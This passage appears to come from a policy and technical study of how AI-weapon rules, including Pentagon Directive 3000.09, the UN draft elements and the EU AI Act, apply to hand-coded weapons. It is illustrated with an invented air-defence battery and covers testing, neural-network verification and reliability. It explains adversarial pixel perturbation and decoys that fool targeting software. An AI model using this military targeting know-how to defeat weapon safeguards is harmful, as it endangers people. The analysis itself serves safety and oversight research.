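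That is easy for a rule with three conditions. It may be much harder for an air defence system with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, some written by engineers who retired long ago. Hand-coded weapons also have data sources. The battery, for example, depends on a list of valid reply codes, and an auditor could ask who entered each code and when it expires.

Whether the clause would have saved the returning jet depends on how much an explanation has to cover. An engineer could say that the battery fires at a jet that sends no reply, which is true and may be enough. If the auditor then asked why silence counts as hostile, the engineer would have to state the assumption that friendly transponders always work. The directive doesn't specify which kind of explanation it requires.

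Only a few duties are specific to AI. Testers must verify that the AI is robust, designers must make it resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing, and tests must confirm that its algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". A duty similar to the last one applies with or without AI. Before the armed forces field any weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. For the battery, that means editing the rule and getting the new version to the airfield.

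The directive's glossary doesn't define AI capabilities. The Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy described AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, which surely include judging whether an aircraft is hostile. But the directive makes one official responsible for testable requirements for "all non-AI elements", so its drafters must have thought that some weapon software falls outside the term. A contractor could therefore argue either that a hand-coded weapon has AI capabilities or that it doesn't.

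### Limits, logs and the loss of a word

The December 2025 draft elements from the UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, are less detailed, but they mention machine learning directly. They call for states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. These limits can apply to hand-coded weapons without rewording. For example, the battery's commander could allow it to fire automatically for six hours, within 40 kilometres, and at no more than eight objects before someone has to authorise it again. The limit on target types is less reliable, because the weapon applies it through its own engagement criteria. A hand-coded weapon restricted to tanks will attack whatever passes its test for the shape and height of a tank.

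According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said on 3 September 2026, the day before the group adopted its report, that he had split one measure of control in two and kept both parts. From his description, this was apparently the measure containing these limits. The December draft had also restricted the weapons to military objects, but the July draft report omitted this restriction. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restore it in a stricter form, limited to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon strikes, regardless of how the weapon recognises a bus.

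The July draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. In the debate of 2 September, according to another United Nations transcript, Britain said that "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing the life cycle, data lineage and decision logic behind an AI system's outputs. It suggested referring only to explainability. The next day's draft instead kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable". According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session, Chile and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots regretted this. Chile said it would still join the consensus, so the word probably did not return on the final day. The idea did not disappear altogether, though. When the chair presented the adopted report a week later, he said that its risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "can be understood",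 according to the United Nations transcript.

The traceability requirement for a hand-coded weapon depends on how "traceable" is defined. The British definition needs adapting because written rules have no training data to trace, although a version history of the rules would serve the same purpose. A speaker from Nottingham University defined traceability as recording, retaining and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, which is possible for any weapon with a recorder. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security wanted to replace the label with a duty to keep operational logs. That seems the best solution, since nobody would have to agree on what traceability means before fitting a recorder.

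The clause on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, applies to rule-based systems unchanged. It concerns the person using the system, who may trust a written rule as readily as a neural network.

### Bias in a hand-built threat library

The December draft also asks states to prevent and mitigate "unintended bias, including bias in data sets". The bias clause was still in the draft of 3 September, and Peru welcomed it. The clause can apply to more than training data, because the signature library that a hand-coded template matcher uses is also a data set.

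Suppose the airfield battery gets such a library. To keep the arithmetic short, each entry holds only a length $L_i$ in metres and a cruising speed $v_i$ in metres per second. For an object of length $L$ and speed $v$, the software calculates its distance from each entry,

$$D_i = \frac{|L-L_i|}{10} + \frac{|v-v_i|}{20},$$

and assigns the object to the entry with the smallest distance. The library has three entries: an enemy bomber (36 metres, 230 metres per second), an enemy fighter (15 and 280) and a large airliner (60 and 250).

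A regional passenger jet approaches, 30 metres long and flying at 220 metres per second. Its distance is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 from the bomber and 4.5 from both the fighter and the airliner, so the software labels it a bomber.

Every entry is accurate, but the choice of entries is biased because the library's compilers wanted to recognise enemies and included only one civilian type. Colijn and Podar (2024), in *The issue of bias*, define bias as any flaw in an algorithmic system that makes a statistical estimate differ from the true value, and this definition fits the library. They objected that the UN draft of September 2024 named only data-set bias and automation bias. Reaching Critical Will similarly distinguishes bias in data sets, in design and in use. The battery could have all three. The missing jet is a gap in the data, and accepting the nearest entry however distant it is was a design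 decision. Bias in use could arise if a crew took a library compiled for one region to another with different air traffic.

The library needs a different remedy from a trained classifier, because proportions matter in training. If 95 per cent of the training examples are hostile, the model will tend to lean towards "hostile". In the library, ten copies of the airliner entry would change nothing, because the software uses only the nearest match. "Representative" therefore has to mean that the library covers every type of aircraft likely to fly in the area. An inspector can check this against the schedules of nearby airports, which is much easier than finding out what a network has failed to learn. The repair is also local, because a new entry for the regional jet affects only the objects that are closer to it than to any other entry.

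Another remedy is to report "no match" when the smallest distance exceeds 1.0, which would leave the jet, at 1.1, unidentified. That would help only if the engagement rule avoided the mistake that killed the pilot with the dead transponder, which was to treat unidentified aircraft as hostile.

### The ban on learning during a mission

The December draft asks states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, "including through real-time machine learning", unless a human intervenes. The clause seems to have survived. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on 4 September that it understands paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has already authorised.

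Fixed code meets this requirement automatically. The battery's thresholds of 250 metres per second and 10 degrees are constants, and a reviewer can confirm that no instruction in the program overwrites them. A classifier frozen before launch meets it just as easily, so the reference to learning affects hardly any existing weapon.

The word "including" broadens the clause. An engineer might add a line to the battery's program that lowers the speed threshold to 200 metres per second when more than five unidentified objects approach at once, so that slower missiles don't get through in a mass attack. A friendly jet returning at 240 metres per second with a dead transponder would be safe on a quiet day, but during a raid it would meet the lowered threshold and the battery would fire. The system would have changed a number that determines what it attacks, without any learning or human intervention.

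This would presumably be acceptable on Türkiye's reading, because people authorised the adjustment in advance. But people also authorise a learning procedure in advance, so the same argument could excuse the kind of weapon that the clause was meant to stop. The important difference is that the commander can know before the mission that the threshold will be either 250 or 200, but may have no idea what value a learning procedure will reach. A better clause would require the people responsible to know the full range of values that a parameter can take during the mission. It would apply to both kinds of system and permit learning within limits that someone had set and tested.

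The clause also doesn't cover changes that people make. If an operator lowers the threshold to 200 at dusk and the night crew doesn't notice, the weapon still complies because a human made the change.

### Prohibiting unpredictable weapons

In 2021 the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. Because the proposal concerns effects, it can also cover a weapon whose code everyone understands. For example, a landmine follows a single rule, but nobody can predict who will step on it ten years later.

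The UN elements contain a narrower version, which covers use but not design and does not mention explanation. The December draft prohibits using a weapon if its effects in attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. The ICRC nevertheless urged states to keep this paragraph, arguing that it and the clause on predictability and explainability together put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The United States told the group on 3 September that it still had technical concerns about the paragraph.

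The Red Cross also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed that call in December. The proposed text covers any such weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines, so the most far-reaching prohibition under discussion takes its wording from a law about one of the simplest hand-coded weapons.

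### Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, but its duties for high-risk civilian AI are a useful comparison because they had to cover both learned and logic-based systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

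Article 9 requires a process for finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life. Article 11 requires technical documentation, Article 12 automatic logs, Article 13 clear instructions for users, and Article 14 human oversight, including awareness of automation bias and a way to stop the system. None of these requirements depends on the system being trained. For the returning jet, the most useful duty might be documentation, because the Act's Annex IV asks developers to record their main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them. The assumption that friendly aircraft always reply looks doubtful once it is written down.

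Article 10, on data, does mostly assume a trained model. It requires the data for training, validation and testing to be relevant and sufficiently representative. Its last paragraph covers systems developed without training a model, and applies the requirements only to their test data. Legislatures rarely adapt a machine-learning duty to hand-coded software in the text itself, but this adaptation is incomplete. Because it mentions only test data, the threat library might escape scrutiny unless the tests happened to include a regional jet.

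Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its general requirements fit any software, but some specific ones apply only to trained models, such as protection against feedback loops in systems that keep learning and against "data poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

### Eleven clauses sorted

The table gives the most likely answer for a purely hand-coded weapon, ignoring the AI Act's military exemption.

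| Clause | Where it appears | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable controls, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off | Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023 | Applies as written | Operators need them with any software |
| Realistic tests against an enemy who adapts | Directive 3000.09, 2012 and 2023 | Applies as written | An enemy can discover a written threshold |
| Limits on duration, area and number of engagements | UN elements | Applies as written | They restrict how people use the weapon |
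| Measures against automation bias | UN elements; AI Act, Article 14 | Applies as written | The bias is in the operator |
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects | UN elements; similar Red Cross proposal | Applies as written | Effects also depend on the surroundings |
| Measures against bias in data sets | UN elements | Applies if adapted | A library needs coverage, not correct proportions |
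| Relevant and representative data | AI Act, Article 10 | Applies if adapted | The Act limits the duty to test data |
| No significant change of mission parameters through real-time learning | UN elements | Met trivially | Fixed code does not learn |
| Technology and data sources that personnel can explain | Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Met trivially by short rules | Staff can recite a rule without questioning its assumptions |
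| Deliberate steps against unintended bias in AI | Pentagon AI principles, 2020 | May miss the main risk | A biased threat library may not count as AI |
| Protection against poisoned training data | AI Act, Article 15 | Misses the main risk | An enemy would imitate the friendly reply instead |

A long and tangled set of hand-written rules would move the clause on explanation from "met trivially" to "applies as written".

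### Faults that the AI clauses leave out

Duties specific to AI rarely mention the faults typical of hand-written code, such as incomplete requirements. The Pentagon wants concrete, testable requirements for the non-AI elements of a weapon, but a requirement like "faster than 250 metres per second with no friendly reply" can be concrete and testable and still be incomplete. A tester would find that the battery's code matches it perfectly, and so would not discover what it leaves out.

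Arithmetic errors can also cause failures. Compass headings run from 0 to 359 degrees, then return to 0. Suppose a missile is flying on a heading of 356 degrees, and the straight line from it to the airfield has a heading of 2 degrees. The real difference is 6 degrees, so the battery should fire. A program that subtracts one heading from the other gets 354, classifies the missile as going elsewhere and does not fire. The fault appears only when an object approaches from almost due south, so tests from other directions would not reveal it.

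Timing faults are harder to reproduce. The battery may need half a second to process a friendly reply in light traffic and two seconds in heavy traffic. If the program applies its rule after one second, it will find an empty field and treat the late reply as a missing one. This endangers a jet with a working transponder, but only when traffic is heavy, so a test with two aircraft on a quiet range would never reveal the fault.

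Operators also change settings, like the threshold that someone lowered at dusk. The directive offers some protection here because its general duties require feedback on the system's status, and its definition of "failure" includes human error, software coding errors and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The five AI principles mention none of these by name. A government that adopted only the principles, or a code of conduct for "AI-enabled" weapons, would have only general language about reliability.

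Newer weapons that use trained models can have these faults too. A trained classifier receives its speeds and headings from hand-written code, so the subtraction error would also give it a wrong heading. It would make more sense to correct the code than to retrain the classifier.

### One set of duties or two

The UN group argued about this question while debating a phrase in the December draft, which said that the law of war applies to all weapons "regardless of the technology used". The chair removed the phrase on 3 September because some rules concern only particular weapons. According to the UN transcript, Russia asked that afternoon for the phrase to be restored, arguing that the law applies to every weapon even if the way it applies depends on the technology. The United States replied that the convention they were meeting under has separate protocols for mines, booby traps and incendiary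 weapons. It offered to say that the law "includes rules" that apply regardless of the technology used to conduct an attack.

Both are right about the law, and the American examples show that special rules for one technology can exist alongside general ones. The case for technology-neutral duties is mostly practical. A mistaken killing does the same harm whether the weapon's rules were hand-written or learned. Neutral duties also avoid disputes over whether a chain of if-then rules counts as AI, and they cover hybrid weapons without requiring anyone to separate the learned parts from the hand-written ones. If the extra duties applied only to learned systems, an army might keep an old template matcher that often mistakes clutter for tanks to avoid the paperwork of adopting a more accurate classifier.

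But neutral duties have to be general, and general duties are easy to satisfy on paper. A duty of "rigorous testing" doesn't require an inspector to ask where the training images came from, whether anyone tested the model on vehicles under snow, or how its scores changed after the last retraining. A careful reader of a hand-coded weapon's program can at least find out what the rule is. Inspectors can't check a trained network that way, so they need some other check. This is a strong argument for extra duties, and the best one.

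The 2023 directive has roughly the right structure, with common duties for all weapons and additional ones where there is AI. Its weakness is that it has no additional duties for hand-written functions. The directive should require records of their assumptions, tests of their timing and logs of changes to their settings, while the additional duties for trained functions should cover data and retraining. Most weapons would then be subject to both sets of additional duties.

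Attaching duties to functions again raises the question of which equipment counts as part of a weapon. EJIL: Talk! warns that under the UN wording, equipment that may only feed a targeting cycle could count as part of an autonomous weapon and might need a legal review. If a hand-coded battery gets its targets from a distant classifier, someone has to examine the classifier's data, which the battery's manufacturer may never have seen.

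## What testing and proof can show about code and about trained models

Almost every text on autonomous weapons requires testing, but testing hand-written code differs from testing a trained network. Code usually comes with a written list of what it should do, and a tester can check each part of the program against that list. Developers can write down what a whole network should do, but they have no list of what each parameter should do.

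### Checking code against its requirements

Civil aviation has detailed methods for checking hand-written software. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* how engineers apply them to the most safety-critical programs on an aircraft. The engineers write verifiable requirements and trace each one to the code that implements it and to tests with normal and abnormal inputs. Then they measure how much of the code those tests ran. If the tests never reached a line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or a programmer added code that nobody requested.

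The weakest measure, statement coverage, only requires the tests to run every line. Branch coverage, which the tutorial calls decision coverage, requires every decision in the program to come out both true and false. Both can miss simple errors. The invented airfield battery should fire only at an object that meets all three of its conditions, on speed, heading and the missing friendly reply. If a programmer types "or" instead of "and", the program will still correctly fire at a test object that meets all three conditions and ignore one that meets none. Those two tests give full branch coverage, but the program would also fire at any airliner flying faster than 250 metres per second.

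Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the battery, four tests are enough:

| Faster than 250 m/s | Within 10 degrees | No friendly reply | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fire |
| No | Yes | Yes | Hold fire |
| Yes | No | Yes | Hold fire |
| Yes | Yes | No | Hold fire |

The mistyped program fires in all four cases, so it fails three of the tests.

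A decision with $n$ yes-or-no conditions has $2^n$ combinations of answers, while MC/DC needs a minimum of about $n+1$ tests. With three conditions, this saves only four tests. With twenty, there are 1,048,576 combinations, and MC/DC needs about 21 tests. A computer that ran 100 tests a second could run every combination in about three hours, although somebody would also have to establish the correct result for each. With 36 conditions, the same computer would need almost 22 years. Hayhurst and colleagues report two expressions with at least 36 conditions among more than 20,000 logical expressions in software from five aircraft units. About four fifths of the expressions had a single condition. NASA's software handbook recommends MC/DC where running every combination is impractical.

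### What full coverage leaves open

The first row of the table describes the friendly jet that is returning with a dead transponder. The battery passes that test by firing.

Coverage can't reveal this mistake because it compares the program with the requirements, and the requirements contain the mistake. Hayhurst and colleagues point out that tests written from the code can't even find a requirement the programmer forgot to implement. The missing behaviour has no line of code to cover. A rule to spare aircraft in the return corridor is missing from both the battery's code and its requirements.

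The tutorial gives a small example of how such assumptions get into a program. A requirement to monitor a stop light could become "red is on if the red lamp is lit" or "red is on if neither green nor yellow is lit". The tutorial treats the two versions as equivalent, which is true as long as exactly one lamp is always lit. If the green bulb burns out, the second version reports red. At a crossroads this is harmless because a false red only makes people stop. The battery's rule similarly identifies an enemy by the absence of a friendly signal, but its false alarms kill people.

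Coverage also treats "faster than 250" as either true or false, so if the programmer typed 350 by mistake, tests with objects flying at 100 and 400 metres per second would all pass. Whether tests reveal an error also depends on how the program is laid out. If one line checks the heading and a later line checks the speed, a tester can exercise the heading line with slow aircraft only. The battery will then hold fire whatever that line calculates, so an error in it may go unnoticed. *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC* (2014) deals with this dependence on structure.

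Aviation engineers disagree about whether MC/DC is worth its cost. Dupuy and Leveson record complaints that it has little to do with safety and finds no errors that ordinary functional tests would miss. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats and colleagues describe the temptation to let a tool generate whatever inputs satisfy the measure. In some experiments, such tests were less effective than random ones. Coverage seems to be a poor goal in itself and most useful for checking tests that people have written from the requirements.

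Model checking goes further than testing by examining every state that a simplified model of the system can reach. Engineers build the model, including the system's modes, clocks and messages, and state a property, for example that the battery never fires before a friendly reply could have arrived. A program called a model checker then either confirms the property or returns a sequence of events that breaks it. This could reveal that the battery doesn't wait long enough for replies in heavy traffic, but only if the engineers' model allows replies to be that late.

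Each added yes-or-no variable can double the number of states, so model checking has the same growth problem as exhaustive testing. Johnson and Butler concluded in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system to suit it. An old air defence program that several generations of programmers have patched may therefore be impossible to verify in practice, even though it is hand-coded.

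### Why coverage doesn't carry over to a network

The code that runs a neural network is short because it repeats the same arithmetic for every neuron. A single photograph can make it run every line, which gives full statement coverage whether or not the network recognises the photograph.

A trained model's behaviour depends on its parameters, and no written requirement corresponds to any one of them. A reviewer can't call the airfield classifier's weight of 0.5 for the corridor an error, because no document gives the correct value. The image classifier VGG-16 has 138 million such parameters.

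Testers could treat each artificial neuron as a condition and look for inputs that switch it both on and off, but they would learn only that they had exercised the neuron, not whether it had worked correctly. The most common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero, so it is in effect either on or off. Testers know from the requirement whether to expect yes or no from the battery's heading condition, but nobody has written down when a particular neuron should be on.

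A whole network can still have requirements, such as recognising 99 per cent of tanks at two kilometres, but testers need other ways to check them.

### Held-out data, shifted data and deliberate attacks

Developers usually test a trained model by setting aside part of the recorded data before training and measuring the model's accuracy on it afterwards. Since the model wasn't trained on these examples, it can't succeed by memorising them. But the held-out data comes from the same source as the training data and usually has the same gaps. If the airfield's recordings include almost no cases of dead transponders, the held-out part will include almost none either.

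Tests under distribution shift use data from a different source than the training data. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a classifier that researchers in Romania trained on photographs of German road signs. It classified 96 per cent of German test signs correctly, but only 88 per cent of Belgian signs and 81.5 per cent of Chinese ones, even though the researchers had removed every type of sign that the German data lacked. The error rate was about five times as high on Chinese signs as on German ones, although a German driver would recognise most of the shapes.

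Weapon testers might photograph vehicles under snow, behind smoke or with a different army's markings, but they can test only the changes they think of.

In adversarial testing, a computer searches for failures. Given an image, it calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the score of a wrong answer, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise that score, and repeats this many times while keeping the total change within a limit. The method takes little computation and finds many failures. At the 2026 competition, a deliberately minimal program that began with this search found 1,007 counterexamples, while the winner found 1,182. However, a failed search doesn't prove that no counterexample exists. One set of problems contained counterexamples that its designers had hidden from standard attacks. The minimal program found none of them, and the winner found 45.

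### Proving that a network's output is stable

A formal proof covers every input in a region, including those nobody has tried. Let $x$ be an input with components $x_i$, such as the brightness values of an image. Let $f_j(x)$ be the network's score for class $j$, and let $k$ be the class with the highest score. The network is stable at $x$ within a radius $\varepsilon$ if, for every input $x'$,

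$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{implies} \quad f_k(x') > f_j(x') \ \text{ for all } j \ne k.$$

In other words, altering each component of the input by at most $\varepsilon$ cannot change the answer. For images, researchers often choose $\varepsilon = 1/255$, which is one step of brightness.

The proof takes two lines for the single-neuron classifier at the airfield. Its formula was $z = -4 + 3s - 0.1d - 7r - 0.5c$, and the battery fires when the score exceeds 0.9, or when $z$ exceeds about 2.2. The friendly jet with a working transponder had $z = -3.5$. Suppose the radar can be wrong by up to 20 metres per second and 2 degrees. The speed error changes $z$ by at most $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, and the heading error changes it by at most $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. So $z$ can't rise above $-2.7$, and the battery holds fire for every measurement in that range.

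The jet with the dead transponder had $z = 3.5$. By the same calculation, $z$ can't fall below 2.7, so the battery fires at the jet for every measurement in the range. The classifier is therefore provably stable there, even though its answer is wrong and kills the pilot. Stability means only that small changes in the measurements don't alter the answer.

Engineers can also try to prove properties that people care about, for example that the battery never fires at an aircraft that sends a friendly reply. The hand-written rule has this property because a missing reply is one of its conditions for firing, but the trained classifier does not. A friendly fighter with a working transponder, flying straight at the airfield at 450 metres per second outside the corridor, gets $z = -4 + 13.5 - 7 = 2.5$ and a score of 0.92, and the battery fires. Testing on held-out data would not reveal this if no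 friendly aircraft in the recordings flew so fast. A verification tool would return this aircraft as a counterexample, and an engineer could then add a hand-written rule that blocks fire at anything that replies.

In a network with many layers, a verification tool calculates the range of values that each neuron can take as the input varies within a given region. A neuron whose range lies entirely above or below zero is always on or always off. If the range includes zero, the tool can use a rough estimate that covers both cases, or split the problem in two. With $m$ undecided neurons there may be $2^m$ cases, the same exponential growth that makes exhaustive testing of code impractical.

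### How far such proofs reach in 2026

The annual competition measures progress on these problems. Each competition problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and, in the regular track, 16 sets of problems. In 2026 there were eleven teams and 24 sets, with 3,373 problems. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

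The table gives the winner's results on six of the sets.

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| MetaRoom, objects in a room | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
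| Vision transformers, tiny photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| German road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The ACAS Xu networks are the most encouraging example for anyone who wants to verify a weapon. They have only five inputs, which describe the aircraft's situation, and people wrote ten properties that their advice should satisfy. When researchers first tried to check these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. A threat classifier that takes speed, heading and a few other measurements would be similar in size.

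Parameter counts can mislead, however, because the difficulty also depends on the type of network and the size of the region. The vision transformers are tiny by current standards, yet the winner left more than a third of their problems unsolved. In MetaRoom, the proofs cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than a drone moves between two frames.

Developers can train a network so that its stability is easier to prove, but this can lower its accuracy. One network for small photographs classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly, and the tool could prove stability for 66 per cent at a radius of 2/255. A network of the same design, trained for a radius of 8/255, classified 57.2 per cent correctly, and the tool could prove stability for 35.5 per cent at that radius. An army would have to choose between a more accurate classifier and one with stronger guarantees.

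A more ambitious set of problems covers distribution shift. A classifier of handwritten digits is joined to a second network that produces slanted versions of each digit, and verification tools must prove that the classifier reads all of them correctly or find a counterexample. The best tools settled all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. The proofs apply to real slanted writing only to the extent that the second network imitates it accurately. Similar proofs for tanks under snow would require a trustworthy model of snow.

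The verification tools can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 tools gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once, and the winner did so once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, and a weapons authority should probably require such proofs too.

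### Adversarial inputs and decoys

Small changes can defeat an image classifier because an image has so many components. Suppose that the single neuron receives 150,528 brightness values between 0 and 1, as VGG-16 does, and that its weights have an average size of 0.01. An attacker raises every value that has a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Together these changes raise $z$ by

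$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

Changing each pixel by at most one step of brightness has raised the image's $z$ from $-3.5$ to $2.4$ and its score from 0.03 to 0.92, so the battery would fire.

A decoy exploits a hand-written rule in a similar way, by passing the software's test without being what the designers wanted to hit. If an enemy sends an unarmed drone straight at the airfield at 260 metres per second, with no reply signal, the drone meets all three conditions and the battery wastes an interceptor on it. An inflatable tank of the right height and shape likewise produces a match in a crude template matcher.

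The rule isn't stable everywhere, either. At 251 metres per second, an error of 2 metres per second can change its output, so it fails the formal definition close to its threshold. But its engineers know exactly where the threshold is, and they can list every combination of speed, heading and silence that will make the system fire. Nobody can write such a list for a large network, and its unstable points may lie next to ordinary images. Researchers built 45 problems for the road-sign networks from only nine photographs, and the winning tool found counterexamples to 36 of them.

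A supervising operator may notice that a tank is inflatable, but can't see a brightness change of one step. On a radar screen, though, the operator is no better than the software at recognizing a decoy drone.

Decoys are probably a more practical threat in war than adversarial images, though they get less attention. An attacker needs access to the weapon's image data to alter every pixel, and most enemies can only change what the camera sees, by painting a vehicle, covering it or building a false one. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, discusses deception without tying it to a technique. In one of her examples, an enemy secretly replaces a tank's sensor feed with false pictures of civilians in front of a building. Real civilians happen to be walking past, so the soldier who holds fire is right only by luck. An enemy who controls the data can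 cause errors whether a person, a rule-based system or a neural network interprets it.

The Pentagon's general duty to test weapons against an enemy who adapts therefore makes sense for both rule-based software and trained networks. Testers should read a rule's conditions and design objects that meet them, but to test a network they need to run a computer search for inputs that fool it, in addition to trying painted vehicles.

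### Thirty thousand trials

Whatever the software, testers can treat it as a closed box and count failures. If it fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 engagements, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure in those trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 10,000. If engineers then repair the software, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the testers have to start the trials again.

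The trials also have to represent real use. Suppose that one returning jet in 10,000 has a dead transponder. A random sample of 30,000 flights will include three such jets on average, with a 5 per cent chance of including none. But if staff at the test range check every transponder before take-off, the trials will include no such jets, however many flights are tested. The bound also applies only to the mixture of conditions in the trials. A classifier that always fails in snow could pass if almost none of the trials took place in snow.

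In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how quickly reliability requirements become impossible to test as they get stricter. Designers of flight controls, for example, might allow a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers would wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

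Their paper also rejects two shortcuts. One is to measure how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs and project the trend. In one experimental program, removing the first six bugs cut the failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to 0.08 per cent. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The other shortcut is to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. This works if the versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli found no adequate grounds for assuming that they do. At the airfield, three teams given the same requirement would write three programs that shoot down the same jet. Three networks trained on the same recordings would probably shoot it down too.

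Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that only claims of relatively modest reliability can be scientifically justified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 also acknowledges the difficulty.

Weapons don't need to be as reliable as flight controls, and targeting decisions are less frequent than a flight computer's ten or more calculations a second. Butler and Finelli accepted that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives few inputs, if each test is quick. So running 30,000 engagements is easily feasible in simulation, though not live. The simulation has to include the right rare events. Short runs will also miss faults that build up over days, like the clock error that made a Patriot battery fail in 1991.

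All of this applies equally to rule-based systems and neural networks, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the system works internally. Hand-written code has an advantage only when engineers examine the code itself, and that advantage shrinks as the code gets longer.

### Two kinds of predictability

People often say that code is predictable and learning is not. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) attributes potentially unpredictable outcomes to the quality, availability and biases of data, and lists the "black box" nature of AI among the technological risks. An earlier UNIDIR study, Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked*, helps to test the common claim by distinguishing technical predictability (whether a system performs as consistently in use as it did in testing) from operational predictability (whether people can anticipate what it will do on a particular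 mission).

The claim is partly right about technical predictability. A short rule behaves the same way over time, and its engineers can work out its output for any input. An image network may fail on inputs that differ only slightly from those it handled in tests. But predictability depends as much on a system's size and purpose as on the technique used to build it. The ACAS Xu networks are learned, but engineers now know whether the property holds for each of the 186 problems. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a large hand-written program whose timing depends on how many aircraft are in the sky.

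How predictable a system is in operation depends mostly on its environment. Butler and Finelli argued that software doesn't wear out and is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, but that its failures still appear random because the environment supplies its inputs in an unpredictable order. This applies to a trained network whose weights are fixed as well as to a rule. A commander who switches the airfield battery to automatic may therefore know its three conditions and still not know what it will fire at.

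It is unclear how much predictability is enough. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which announced Holland Michel's study, noted that states had no agreed way to measure or enforce thresholds. According to *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, the study recommended developing standard metrics for grading systems. Such metrics would have to account for both the weapon and the place where it operates. If the air force sends returning jets to another base while the battery is on automatic, the battery becomes much safer for their pilots, even though its code and test results haven't changed.

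## What air defence accidents show about human control

Air defence systems have the longest combat record of any weapons that choose targets mostly by hand-written rules. The Phalanx ship gun entered service in 1980 and Patriot in 1984. Between them, Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis system have shot down friendly jets and an airliner, and failed to fire at a real missile. Investigators have generally been able to work out why, but the operators rarely knew enough at the time to prevent these failures.

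### Who decides to fire

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software sorts each one into a category such as aircraft, ballistic missile, cruise missile or anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), the sorting depends on factors such as the object's flight profile, its origin and whether it is obeying the airspace rules for friendly aircraft. The battery also checks for a friendly transponder reply. Two operators see the results as symbols on a screen.

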